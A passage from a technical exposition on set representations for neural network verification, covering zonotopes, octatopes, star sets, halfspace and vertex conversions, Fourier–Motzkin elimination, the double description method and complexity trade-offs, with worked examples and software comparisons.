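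A zonotope can reach the bound in an ordinary image problem. Suppose every pixel may change by up to ε independently, and the whole picture may also get brighter or darker by up to s. For a 28 by 28 image, this adds one generator, (s, s, …, s), to the 784 generators of the box. (Assume that the values stay away from 0 and 1.) The halfspace form now has two kinds of row:

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε + s for each pixel, and |(xᵢ − cᵢ) − (xⱼ − cⱼ)| ≤ 2ε for each pair of pixels.

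The box had 1,568 rows, and the new set has 615,440. With two pixels, c = 0 and ε = s = 1, the new set is the same hexagon as before.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes are different classes

Some zonotopes are not boxes. The generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), with centre 0, give the square defined by |x + y| ≤ 2 and |x − y| ≤ 2, whose corners lie on the axes. It contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), but any box containing those two points also contains (2, 2), which is outside the square.

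Some polytopes are not zonotopes. The first section gave the example of a triangle, which lacks central symmetry. Every zonotope has this symmetry because the points given by coefficients α and −α are opposite each other through its centre. If a triangle had a centre of symmetry, reflection through it would swap two corners and leave the third fixed, or leave all three fixed. Any fixed corner would have to be the centre. But the centre of a symmetric shape lies midway between other points of the shape, and a corner never does.

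In the plane, every centrally symmetric polygon is a zonotope. In three dimensions, each face must also be centrally symmetric, as Althoff notes. The octahedron |x| + |y| + |z| ≤ 1 is centrally symmetric but has triangular faces, so it isn't a zonotope.

These differences affect the properties that users can state. The throttle constraint from the previous section, which requires that the output not exceed the input, gave a triangle of acceptable pairs, and a triangle is not a zonotope. The set of outputs for which "dog" scores highest is not a zonotope either, because it is unbounded and zonotopes are always bounded. Gehr and colleagues allowed for this by accepting a zonotope as the input region and a conjunction of linear inequalities as the output condition.

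### Octagons, hexatopes and octatopes

Other classes allow a little more freedom than boxes or zonotopes. In program analysis, an octagon is a set defined by inequalities on one or two variables with coefficients 1 or −1, such as x ≤ 3, x − y ≤ 2 or −x − y ≤ 5. It has at most eight edges in the plane and needs at most 2n² rows in n dimensions. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) lists octagons among the sets that can replace a network's weights when a smaller network stands in for a larger one.

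Every box is an octagon and every octagon is a polyhedron. Octagons and zonotopes overlap, but neither class contains the other. The triangle x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1 is an octagon but not a zonotope. A parallelogram with an edge along (2, 1) is a zonotope, but the row for that edge has coefficients 1 and −2, which an octagon can't have.

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, combine the two ideas. They keep the affine map that defines a zonotope and replace the cube of coefficients with a more flexible set:

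- A hexatope is an affine image of a set defined by differences, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b.
- An octatope is an affine image of an octagon, so it also allows sums, αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ b.

A star set allows any linear inequalities as constraints on the coefficients. Bak and colleagues place hexatopes and octatopes "firmly between zonotopes and linear star sets" in expressive power.

That ordering holds only if the number of generators is fixed. A triangle with corners P, Q and R consists of the points P + α₂(Q − P) + α₁(R − Q) with 0 ≤ α₁ ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. These inequalities are difference constraints if we treat a bound on one variable as a bound on its difference from a variable fixed at zero, so the triangle is a hexatope. With a longer chain 0 ≤ α₁ ≤ α₂ ≤ … ≤ 1, we can use the same construction to write any bounded polytope as a hexatope from its list of corners, though some polytopes need a great many generators.

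The restriction on the coefficients makes it easier, in theory, to maximise a linear function. Bak and colleagues reduce this task to minimum-cost flow, the problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost. Known algorithms solve it in a number of steps that depends only on the size of the network, not on the size of the numbers involved. Nobody has found such an algorithm for linear programs in general.

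### What the restrictions make easier

Verifiers use zonotopes mainly because affine layers are easy to apply to them. If a layer computes Wx + d, it maps the zonotope with centre c and generators gᵢ to the zonotope with centre Wc + d and generators Wgᵢ. The result is exact, and computing it takes one matrix multiplication.

An affine layer usually maps a box to a set that is not a box, but the smallest box enclosing that set is easy to compute. Take the square with x and y between −1 and 1, and a layer that outputs a = x + y and b = x − y. The image is a square standing on one corner, with area 8. Interval arithmetic encloses it in the box with a and b between −2 and 2, which has area 16. If the next layer computes a + b, the box gives the range −4 to 4, although a + b equals 2x and stays between −2 and 2. A zonotope gives the correct range because a and b share the same coefficients α,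 so the y terms cancel.

Checking the output is also simple when each piece of the violation set has only one row, as in robustness verification. To prove that "dog" outscores "cat" everywhere in an output zonotope, we compute the largest value of y_cat − y_dog with the extent formula and check that it is negative. For ten labels, this takes nine sums and doesn't require a linear program or a list of facets.

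Zonotopes lose this advantage under intersection. The intersection of two boxes is either empty or a box, and we find it by taking the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound for each coordinate. The intersection of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope. For example, the unit square [0, 1]² and the tilted square |x| + |y| ≤ 1 are both zonotopes, but their intersection is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is not. In halfspace form, we intersect two polytopes by combining their lists of rows.

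Adding even one inequality to a zonotope can leave a set that is not a zonotope. For example, cutting the unit square with x + y ≤ 1 leaves a triangle. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) represents such cuts exactly by adding a generator and a linear equation on the coefficients, but the result is a constrained zonotope, not an ordinary one. Verifying ReLU layers repeatedly requires these cuts to separate a neuron's active case from its inactive one.

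### Specified sets and computed sets

A user gives the verifier a precondition and a postcondition. During the proof, the verifier computes further sets that contain the possible values at each layer, and these don't have to take the same form as the user's sets. Albarghouthi treats converting the user's input set into the verifier's own type of set as a separate step, before any layer is analysed. A zonotope-based verifier can represent a box exactly, but it has to enclose a triangle in something larger, which can cause false alarms. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, give every tool its specifications in VNN-LIB, whatever sets the tool uses internally. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report this for the eight teams of 2025 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report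 it for 2026 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Zonotopes were first used in neural network verification as computed sets. Gehr and colleagues' AI2 was the first system to verify neural networks by abstract interpretation, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). Abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis, replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. If every value in the simpler set satisfies the postcondition, so does every possible value.

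Gehr and colleagues illustrate the choice of set with four inputs: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them has area 4. Their zonotope is a half-size copy of the hexagon above, centred at (1, 2), with area 3. The smallest polytope has area 2. A layer then computes 2x₁ − x₂, and the property requires the result to be at least −2. The minimum over the box is −3, so the proof fails. The minimum is −2 over the zonotope and −1 over the polytope, so either set is enough to prove the property.

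For each ReLU, AI2 splits the zonotope where the neuron's input is zero and encloses each part in a new zonotope. It sets the neuron's value to zero in the negative part, then encloses both results in a single zonotope. Every enclosure can add points that the network never produces. AI2 can also keep multiple zonotopes, up to a fixed number, so the computed set is a union of convex pieces. If it exceeds that limit, it merges two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have nearby centres.

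Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced DeepZ, which avoids the cutting and merging. Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. DeepZ replaces max(0, z) with

λz + μ + μα, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −lu/(2(u − l)), and α is a new coefficient between −1 and 1.

This encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram, and Singh and colleagues prove that no parallelogram of this type has a smaller area. The smallest convex set around the graph is a triangle with half that area, but a triangle isn't a zonotope. If the input is never negative or never positive, the neuron is affine on the whole set and DeepZ treats it exactly.

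In the toy network, with inputs between 1 and 2, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so λ = ½ and μ = ¼. DeepZ's formula then allows the hidden value h to range from −½ to 1, although ReLU never outputs a negative number. The two neurons in the next layer now seem to take both signs, so each adds another generator, and the final range for y is −⅓ to 2. This proves y > −1, the property from the first section. Interval arithmetic keeps h between 0 and 1, so it gives the exact range for y, 0 to 2. Zonotopes track how neurons depend on each other better than boxes do, but they can give looser bounds after a ReLU.

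Many later verifiers went back to describing their computed sets with inequalities. Albarghouthi describes a polyhedral domain, introduced by Singh and others in 2019, that limits the number of constraints. It gives each neuron a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons, then substitutes these bounds back, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that Huan Zhang's team won VNN-COMP in 2024 for the fourth year in a row. The team's toolkit, α,β-CROWN, also propagates linear bounds, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

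Zonotopes also remain in use. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) propagates them through a network much as DeepZ does, adding one generator for each ReLU whose input can take both signs.

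## Algorithms that convert other descriptions to halfspace form

A zonotope is symmetric enough that a formula gives its inequalities directly. Other descriptions, such as a list of corner points or inequalities with variables besides the network's inputs and outputs, need general algorithms. We can always convert either of these to Ax ≤ b, but the result can have exponentially many rows. It is often better to keep the extra variables, because linear programs can use them directly.

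### The Minkowski–Weyl theorem

The Minkowski–Weyl theorem guarantees that a conversion exists, since it states that a bounded set is an intersection of finitely many halfspaces if and only if it is the convex hull of finitely many points. An unbounded polyhedron also needs rays, as Fukuda explains in *Polyhedral computation FAQ*. For example, the quadrant x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 has one corner, (0, 0), and two rays, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each point in the quadrant is the corner plus a non-negative combination of these directions.

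Elimination proves one half of the theorem. A point x is in the convex hull of v₁, …, vₖ exactly when there are weights λ₁, …, λₖ with

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1, and every λᵢ ≥ 0.

Eliminating the weights, as we did with a zonotope's coefficients, leaves linear inequalities in x alone, so the hull is a polyhedron.

An algorithm that turns inequalities into corners can also turn corners into inequalities, because of a symmetry between the two called duality. The inequality a·x ≤ b holds on the whole hull exactly when b − a·vᵢ ≥ 0 for each listed point vᵢ. The pairs (a, b) that meet this condition form a polyhedron with one inequality for each point, so the same algorithm can be applied to it.

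The difficulty in converting between descriptions is the number of rows or corners, while the individual numbers cause little trouble. Kaibel and Pfetsch note in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* that if one description uses only rational numbers, so can the other, and that the length of each number grows only polynomially.

### The double description method

Motzkin, Raiffa, Thompson and Thrall published the double description method in 1953. In its original direction, it takes inequalities one at a time and updates a list of corners. The program cdd also runs it in reverse, from points to inequalities, as McGill University's *cdd/cdd+ Reference Manual* explains.

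1. Choose n + 1 points that do not all lie in one hyperplane. Their hull is a simplex, which is a triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in space. Any n of the points determine a hyperplane, and the remaining point shows which side of it to keep. This gives n + 1 rows.
2. Take the next point v and compute the slack b − a·v for each row. If no slack is negative, v is already in the hull, and the rows stay as they are.
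3. Otherwise, delete each row with negative slack. Pair it with every adjacent row that has positive slack, and add the two rows with positive weights chosen so that the new row has zero slack at v. (Two rows are adjacent if their facets share a face of dimension n − 2, which in the plane is a corner.)
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no points are left.

For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the first step does everything. The line through (0, 0) and (0, 1) is x = 0, and the third corner lies to the right of it, so the row is x ≥ 0. The line through (0, 0) and (2, 0) gives y ≥ 0 in the same way. The line through (2, 0) and (0, 1) is x + 2y = 2. At (0, 0) the left-hand side is 0, so the row is x + 2y ≤ 2. The halfspace form of the triangle is

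x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + 2y ≤ 2.

Adding a fourth point, (2, 1), shows the update. The row −x ≤ 0 has slack 2 there, −y ≤ 0 has slack 1, and x + 2y ≤ 2 has slack −2, so we delete the last one. It shares a corner with each of the other two, which gives two new rows:

- 2·(x + 2y ≤ 2) plus 2·(−x ≤ 0) gives 4y ≤ 4, or y ≤ 1.
- 1·(x + 2y ≤ 2) plus 2·(−y ≤ 0) gives x ≤ 2.

The new polytope is the rectangle 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, as a sketch of the four points confirms.

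Checking adjacency keeps the list short. Without this check, the method would combine every deleted row with every row of positive slack, and most of the new rows would be redundant. Liang and colleagues face the same growth in the number of corners. Their verifier stores each set in vertex form because they know of no efficient conversion in high dimensions. To cut a set where a neuron's input is zero, it joins each corner on the positive side to each corner on the negative side and finds where the segment crosses zero. A set with M corners can produce M²/4 crossing points. The verifier keeps only one of them for each corner it cuts off, so the list doesn't grow. The resulting set can leave out outputs that the network produces, so this method is acceptable for finding violations but not for proving that there are none.

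The main weakness of double description is that its intermediate polytopes can be far larger than the final one, as Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026) point out in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*. For example, suppose we want the corners of the set defined by 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for 20 variables and x₁ + … + x₂₀ ≤ 1. If the method processes the bounds first, it builds a cube with 1,048,576 corners, and the last inequality then removes all but 21 of them. If it starts with xᵢ ≥ 0 and the sum inequality, it never has more than 21 corners. By duality, a bad order of points can cause the same problem when we convert points to inequalities.

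### Quickhull and reverse search

Quickhull also adds one point at a time. For each facet, it stores a list of points beyond that facet, and it adds the farthest of these next. Many other points then fall inside the hull and need no further processing. Fukuda describes the method behind qhull, the usual implementation of Quickhull, as a sort of dual of double description. He rates qhull as highly efficient for nondegenerate input, which here means that no n + 1 of the given points lie on a common hyperplane.

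Reverse search, which Avis and Fukuda introduced in 1992, doesn't need to store the list it is building. It is easiest to describe for finding corners. From any corner, the simplex algorithm moves to neighbouring corners until it reaches the one where a chosen linear function is largest. With a fixed rule for choosing moves, every corner except the best one has exactly one next corner, so the moves form a tree with the best corner at its root. Reverse search starts at the root and follows the moves backwards, checking at each corner which neighbours have a move that leads to it. It can output each corner as it finds it, and separate branches of the tree can be searched in parallel.

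The search is slower on degenerate polytopes, which have a corner that lies on more than n facets. The simplex algorithm identifies a corner by n rows that hold with equality there, and several sets of rows can identify such a corner. For example, each corner of an octahedron lies on four facets, any three of which determine it, so the search can meet the corner up to four times. In the ten-dimensional version of the octahedron, each corner lies on 512 facets.

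### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

A lifted form describes a polytope with auxiliary variables. A point x belongs to the polytope if there are values of those variables that, together with x, satisfy a list of linear constraints. Zonotopes have this form, with the coefficients α as auxiliary variables. A star set uses the same formula but allows any linear inequalities on the coefficients:

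x = c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with Cα ≤ d.

Liu and colleagues define convex star sets this way, as affine images of an arbitrary polytope.

A constrained zonotope keeps the bounds −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 and adds linear equations on the coefficients, Aα = b. The triangle left after cutting the unit square with x + y ≤ 1 shows how the two forms differ. The square consists of the points (½, ½) + α₁(½, 0) + α₂(0, ½), so x + y = 1 + ½(α₁ + α₂), and the cut becomes α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. A star set simply includes this row. A constrained zonotope needs an equation, so we add a third coefficient with a generator of zero and require

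α₁ + α₂ − α₃ = −1.

Since α₃ lies between −1 and 1, the sum α₁ + α₂ lies between −2 and 0, as required. The same method turns any bounded star set into a constrained zonotope, once we rescale the coefficients to lie between −1 and 1.

Both forms suit ReLU networks. An affine layer changes only the centre and the generators, as with a zonotope. A ReLU requires the cut a·x ≥ 0, which becomes one inequality on the coefficients, a·c + Σαᵢ(a·gᵢ) ≥ 0, so a star set needs only one more constraint row.

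Conversion to halfspace form is simple if the generators are linearly independent. In the triangle above, α₁ = 2x − 1 and α₂ = 2y − 1, and substituting these into the constraints gives inequalities in x and y. The same method works for a uniform change in brightness, although the resulting set is flat. If every pixel changes by the same amount α, with |α| ≤ ε, then α = x₁ − c₁. The halfspace form consists of |x₁ − c₁| ≤ ε and the equations xᵢ − cᵢ = x₁ − c₁ for all other pixels. If the generators are dependent, substitution removes only some of the coefficients, and the rest require elimination.

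### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

Fourier–Motzkin elimination is the method that was used to remove "there exists" from linear formulas and to show that a zonotope is a polytope. To eliminate a variable z, it keeps the rows that don't involve z and replaces the others with one row for each pairing of a lower bound on z with an upper bound on z.

If p rows bound z from below and q from above, the pairs give pq new rows. With m rows split evenly between the two kinds, the result has m²/4. The previous section's image example, with separate pixel changes of up to ε and a shared brightness change of up to s, reaches this number. With a single auxiliary variable β for the brightness, the set is

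|xᵢ − cᵢ − sβ| ≤ ε for each of 784 pixels, and |β| ≤ 1.

This makes 1,570 rows, of which 785 bound β from below and 785 from above. Eliminating β gives 785² = 616,225 rows. We can drop 785 of these because they reduce to the trivial inequalities −ε ≤ ε or −1 ≤ 1. The other 615,440 are exactly the rows the zonotope formula produced.

Repeated elimination can produce far more rows. If every step splits the rows evenly, k steps turn m rows into 4(m/4)^(2ᵏ). For 100 rows, this is 2,500 after one step, about 1.6 million after two and 610 billion after three. After five steps it is about 10⁴⁵, but nearly all of those rows would be redundant. The final polytope has at most 2¹⁰⁰ facets, or about 10³⁰, because each facet comes from a different face of the original polytope, and a face is determined by which of the 100 rows hold with equality. Implementations therefore remove redundant rows between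 steps, which requires solving linear programs.

Some polytopes have long lists even without redundant rows. The L1 ball is the set of points whose coordinates have absolute values that add up to at most 1. In the plane, |x| + |y| ≤ 1 isn't a linear inequality, but two auxiliary variables express it with five:

x ≤ t₁, −x ≤ t₁, y ≤ t₂, −y ≤ t₂, t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1.

We first eliminate t₁. Its lower bounds are x and −x, and its only upper bound is 1 − t₂, so the new rows are x ≤ 1 − t₂ and −x ≤ 1 − t₂. Now t₂ has the lower bounds y and −y and the upper bounds 1 − x and 1 + x. Pairing them gives

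x + y ≤ 1, x − y ≤ 1, −x + y ≤ 1, −x − y ≤ 1,

one row for each choice of signs in ±x ± y ≤ 1. These are the four edges of a square standing on one corner.

In n dimensions the lifted form has 2n + 1 rows, two for each coordinate and one for the sum. Each elimination doubles the number of rows that come from the sum, so the final list has 2ⁿ rows. None is redundant. For a row with signs s₁, …, sₙ, the point with coordinates sᵢ(1 + δ)/n, for a small positive δ, violates the row because the left-hand side is 1 + δ. Every other row differs in at least one sign, so its left-hand side at this point is at most (1 + δ)(n − 2)/n, which is less than 1. Removing the violated row would therefore wrongly admit the point.

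### How large the other description can be

The cube and the L1 ball show that either form can be exponentially longer than the other. The last line of the table shows that a polytope with as many corners as the L1 ball can need even more halfspaces.

| Polytope | Corners | Facets |
|---|---|---|
| Cube in n dimensions | 2ⁿ | 2n |
| L1 ball in n dimensions | 2n | 2ⁿ |
| L1 ball in ten dimensions | 20 | 1,024 |
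| Cyclic polytope in ten dimensions | 20 | 4,004 |

A cyclic polytope is the convex hull of points on the curve (t, t², …, tⁿ). McMullen's upper bound theorem states that no polytope with the same dimension and number of corners has more facets. For v corners, the maximum is

C(v − ⌈n/2⌉, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(v − ⌊n/2⌋ − 1, ⌈n/2⌉ − 1),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding up and down. In the plane this equals v, since a polygon has as many edges as corners. In a fixed dimension, it grows like v to the power ⌊n/2⌋. By duality, the same formula gives the largest number of corners for a given number of facets. Kaibel and Pfetsch report that an algorithm by Chazelle matches this growth and is therefore optimal in the worst case for any fixed dimension.

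Typical polytopes can have far fewer facets. Fukuda cites a result that, for random points on a sphere, the expected number of facets is eventually proportional to the number of points. But the constant grows quickly with the dimension: it is 2 in three dimensions, about 32 in five, about 870,000 in ten and about 200 billion in fifteen. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) claims that double description takes time proportional to f² on average for random polytopes with f facets, and similar caution applies there. These results are encouraging for a controller with five inputs but not for an image classifier.

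### Enumeration in time polynomial in the output

No algorithm can print 2ⁿ rows in time polynomial in n, so a fairer standard allows time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. Nobody knows whether any algorithm meets this standard for all bounded polytopes. Kaibel and Pfetsch list the problem as open both from points to inequalities and from inequalities to points, and show that the two directions are equally hard.

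Some algorithms meet the standard in special cases. In n dimensions, reverse search meets it for simple polytopes, where each corner lies on exactly n facets, and another algorithm meets it for simplicial polytopes, where each facet has exactly n corners. *Enumerating Vertices of 0/1-Polyhedra associated with 0/1-Totally Unimodular Matrices* (Elbassioni and Makino, 2017) reports a stronger result for polytopes whose corners all have coordinates 0 or 1, where the time between one corner and the next is polynomial in the size of the input. *Polynomial time vertex enumeration of convex polytopes of bounded branch-width* (2014) gives an algorithm that meets the standard for polytopes whose matrix breaks up into loosely connected groups of columns.

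For unbounded polyhedra, deciding whether a list of corners is incomplete is NP-hard, according to *Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension* (2014). An enumeration algorithm that ran in time polynomial in the input and output sizes would therefore imply P = NP, because it could decide this by running until it printed more corners than the list contains or reached its time bound for a list of that length. For bounded polytopes, the difficulty of this decision is unknown.

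A fast test of whether a list of a bounded polytope's corners is complete would be enough to enumerate all of them. Fukuda explains the argument, which he attributes to folklore. The algorithm forces the first inequality to hold with equality and tests whether the list contains every corner of the resulting face. If it does, the algorithm moves on to the second inequality. If it doesn't, the algorithm stays on that face, forces another inequality to equality and tests again. In n dimensions, n independent equations leave a single point, which is a new corner. Every test that finds the list incomplete leads to a new corner, so the number of tests stays polynomial in the size of the input and output.

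Allamigeon and colleagues report that, as of 2026, nobody knows whether every complete list of a polytope's vertices has a short proof of completeness that a computer could check in polynomial time. A missing vertex is enough to prove that a list is incomplete.

### The L1 constraints of Neurify-DAVE

These worst cases occur in a published benchmark. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) tested their verifier, Neurify, on a self-driving network called DAVE. Of the benchmark's 200 properties, 50 limit the L1 distance from an original image, so the total change over all 30,000 inputs may be at most ε.

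Over the original variables, this set needs one row for each choice of 30,000 signs, or 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with 9,031 digits. The lifted form needs only 60,001 rows and 30,000 extra variables. It has two rows for each input, xᵢ − cᵢ ≤ tᵢ and cᵢ − xᵢ ≤ tᵢ, and one row for t₁ + … + t₃₀₀₀₀ ≤ ε. Only 150,000 entries of the matrix are non-zero, and storing just those takes a megabyte or two.

Limits on pixel values add two rows per input but can shorten the plain form. A pixel that is already black can only get brighter, so its absolute value needs only one sign, and each such pixel halves the number of rows. Even with 29,900 such pixels, 2¹⁰⁰ rows would remain.

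Shriver and colleagues state that these constraints can be written as a halfspace polytope, and they count all 50 properties as supported by their reduction algorithm. This is true in principle, but the algorithm's matrix has columns only for inputs and outputs, so applying it directly would require the long list. Adding the tᵢ as extra inputs that the network ignores would solve this. Their implementation accepts only boxes as input constraints, so it doesn't face the issue, and it supports the benchmark's 50 box properties but none of the L1 ones.

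Wang and colleagues instead report handling the L1 and Euclidean constraints with solvers that support quadratic constraints, and name Gurobi as the solver for the Euclidean properties. They write the L1 constraint as Σ|xᵢ| ≤ ε, where xᵢ is the change in input i, and describe both constraints as "no longer linear". The L1 formula is nonlinear because it contains absolute values, but the set it defines is still a polytope. Liu and colleagues accordingly list the L1 norm among those that lead to linear constraints. With the variables tᵢ added, an ordinary linear programming solver is enough, such as the lp_solve library that Neurify used for its other constraints.

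Some calculations don't need rows at all. The largest value of a linear function a·x over this set is

a·c + ε·max|aᵢ|,

because the best strategy is to spend the whole allowance on the input with the largest coefficient. A verifier that computes linear bounds on the output can therefore handle the L1 constraint in one pass through 30,000 numbers. It needs the lifted form once it adds other inequalities, for example when it splits a ReLU into two cases.

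### Keeping the auxiliary variables

A linear program can treat auxiliary variables like any others, so they don't need to be eliminated. Maximising a function of x over all pairs (x, t) gives the same answer as maximising it over the polytope, because each x in the polytope has at least one suitable t. The running time depends on the length of the lifted form. For vertex form, Fukuda similarly recommends testing whether a point is in a convex hull by solving a linear program for the weights, because computing the inequalities first usually takes too much computation.

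Lifting can also make a zonotope's description much shorter. The previous section's zonotope with 20 generators in ten dimensions can have 335,920 facets, but its lifted form has ten equations and 40 bounds.

Auxiliary variables can be used in a precondition or a violation set because the verifier is already searching for an x and can search for a t as well. They are less useful for describing acceptable outputs, because a violation is then an output for which no t satisfies the constraints, and finding one isn't a linear program. Suppose the acceptable outputs form an L1 ball in m dimensions, with m at least 2. The points just outside the middle of each facet, which we used above to show that no row is redundant, are all violations. The midpoint of any two of them is inside the ball, so no convex piece of the violation set can contain both. The violation set therefore has at least 2ᵐ pieces,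 which is only 4 for two outputs but 1,024 for ten.

Lifted forms also avoid the enormous number of facets needed to approximate a Euclidean ball. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in 2001 that, for n dimensions and relative error δ, a number of rows and extra variables proportional to n·log(1/δ) is enough. Their construction has two parts:

- A regular polygon can be folded onto itself along its lines of symmetry until only half of one edge remains. Each fold replaces a number by its absolute value, which takes two rows, and doubles the number of edges that the description covers. A polygon with 32 edges needs 14 rows.
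- The length of a long vector can be computed in pairs. We bound the length of (x₁, x₂) by a new variable, do the same for (x₃, x₄), then combine the two new variables, and so on.

A 784-pixel image requires 783 pairs in ten rounds. Using a 32-sided polygon for each pair takes fewer than 11,000 rows and about 5,500 extra variables, and every point of the resulting set is at most 5% farther from the centre than the ball's surface. Without the extra variables, even the octagon's 8% accuracy would take more than 10³²⁶ rows.

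### Rounding errors, exact arithmetic and software

Computers usually store numbers with about 16 significant digits, and small rounding errors can change the result of a conversion. For example, the point (0.1, 0.2) lies on the edge x + y = 0.3 of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). In standard floating-point arithmetic, however, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3. If the point is added to the triangle, the program treats it as outside and replaces the edge with two that are almost parallel. Exact arithmetic prevents this only if the input is also exact, which means entering 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 and not as its binary approximation.

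The effect of an error on verification depends on the direction of the conversion. If a program turns points into inequalities and misses an inequality, the set becomes too large, which can cause false alarms but hides no violation. An inequality a·x ≤ b that is slightly too tight is more dangerous, because it can cut off real inputs. We can repair it by setting b to the largest value of a·v over the given points v, rounded up. Wang and colleagues used outward rounding in Neurify's own calculations for the same reason. If a program turns inequalities into corners and misses a corner, the set becomes too small, and a verifier that relies on it could wrongly report that a property holds.

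Löhne (2020), in *Approximate Vertex Enumeration*, adapts the double description method to produce a polytope that is close to the correct one but may have a different arrangement of faces. He bounds the error in two and three dimensions without further assumptions, but his proof for higher dimensions requires strong conditions.

Allamigeon and colleagues instead check the finished list of corners. Each corner covers the directions in which it is the farthest point of the polytope, and a list is complete exactly when its corners cover every direction. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), for example, only (0, 1) covers the direction (−1, 2), so a list without that corner would be incomplete. Their checker, written for the proof assistant Rocq, verifies completeness from a certificate built with the output of an ordinary program. The checker typically runs 1.5 to 5 times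 faster than the original enumeration. The computer-checked proof of its correctness still relies on two results that they have proved only on paper.

Fukuda's comparison of conversion programs shows how the choice of method affects arithmetic and speed.

| Program | Method | Arithmetic | Works best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| cddlib | Double description | Floating-point or exact | Highly degenerate polytopes |
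| lrslib (lrs) | Reverse search | Exact | Nondegenerate polytopes |
| qhull | Quickhull | Floating-point | Nondegenerate polytopes |
| porta | Fourier–Motzkin elimination | Exact unless integers overflow | Combinatorial polytopes, such as those with 0/1 corners |

He warns that cddlib's floating-point version is much faster than its exact version but may give a wrong answer. Allamigeon and colleagues say that cddlib and lrslib are highly optimised and have interfaces for languages including Python, Julia and Rust.

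Two other packages work with sets more broadly. LazySets, the Julia package from which Liu and colleagues took their set definitions, can store an operation such as an affine map or an intersection and compute an explicit description only on request. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from Althoff's group, has separate types for zonotopes, constrained zonotopes and polytopes, and converts between them.

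## Complexity results and the preference for halfspace form

Converting a polytope from one form to another can take exponential time, so a verifier usually keeps each set in the form it received or computed. That form determines which operations are fast. Halfspace form suits stating and checking constraints, while zonotopes and lifted forms suit pushing a set through the layers of a network. No choice of form makes verification easy in general, because either ReLUs or unions can make it NP-hard.

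### Nine operations in four forms

In this table, "LP" means that one or more linear programs of manageable size are enough. "Long" means that the result can be exponentially longer than the input.

| Operation | Halfspace | Vertex | Zonotope | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a point | Substitute | LP | LP | LP |
| Emptiness | LP | Immediate | Never empty | LP |
| Intersection | Stack the rows | Long | May not be a zonotope | Combine the constraints |
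| Preimage under an affine map | Multiply matrices | Long or unbounded | May not be a zonotope | Substitute |
| Complement | One halfspace per row | Needs the facets | Needs the facets | Needs the facets |
| Linear optimisation | LP | Compare the points | Formula | LP |
| Affine image | Elimination, often long | Map the points | Map the generators | Map the generators |
| Convex hull of two sets | Long | Merge the lists | May not be a zonotope | Add variables |
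| Containment in a set of the same form | LP | LP | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

In halfspace form, a point y belongs to the set if it satisfies every row of Ay ≤ b. To test whether the set is empty, we solve one linear program, which either finds a point or proves that none exists. To intersect two sets, we combine their lists of rows. The preimage of the set under the map y = Wx + d is AWx ≤ b − Ad, which has the same number of rows even if W has no inverse. The complement is a union of open halfspaces, one for each row.

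Maximising a linear function over a polytope in halfspace form is a linear program. Freund and Orlin (1985), in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems*, note that solving it takes polynomial but "by no means negligible" time. In vertex form, we only have to compare the function's values at the listed points.

An affine image contains every y for which some x satisfies Ax ≤ b and y = Wx + d. To find its rows, we have to eliminate x, unless W is invertible and we can substitute for x. A convex hull can have many facets that neither original set has. To check containment, we maximize each row of the outer set over the inner set, which takes one linear program per row.

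Taking a convex hull in halfspace form, or an intersection in vertex form, can make the description exponentially longer. The simplices "every xᵢ ≥ 0 and the sum at most 1" and "every xᵢ ≤ 0 and the sum at least −1" have n + 1 rows each. Their convex hull is the L1 ball, which has 2ⁿ facets, so in ten dimensions 22 rows become 1,024. In vertex form, the simplices "every xᵢ ≥ 0 and the sum at most n" and "every xᵢ ≤ 1 and the sum at least 0" have n + 1 corners each. Their intersection is the unit cube, which has 2ⁿ corners, so in ten dimensions 22 corners become 1,024.

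Lifted form avoids both problems. The convex hull of two non-empty polytopes A₁x ≤ b₁ and A₂x ≤ b₂ consists of the points

x = p + q, with A₁p ≤ λb₁, A₂q ≤ (1 − λ)b₂ and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

Here p is λ times a point of the first polytope, and q is 1 − λ times a point of the second. (If λ = 0, then A₁p ≤ 0, which forces p to be zero because the first polytope is bounded.)

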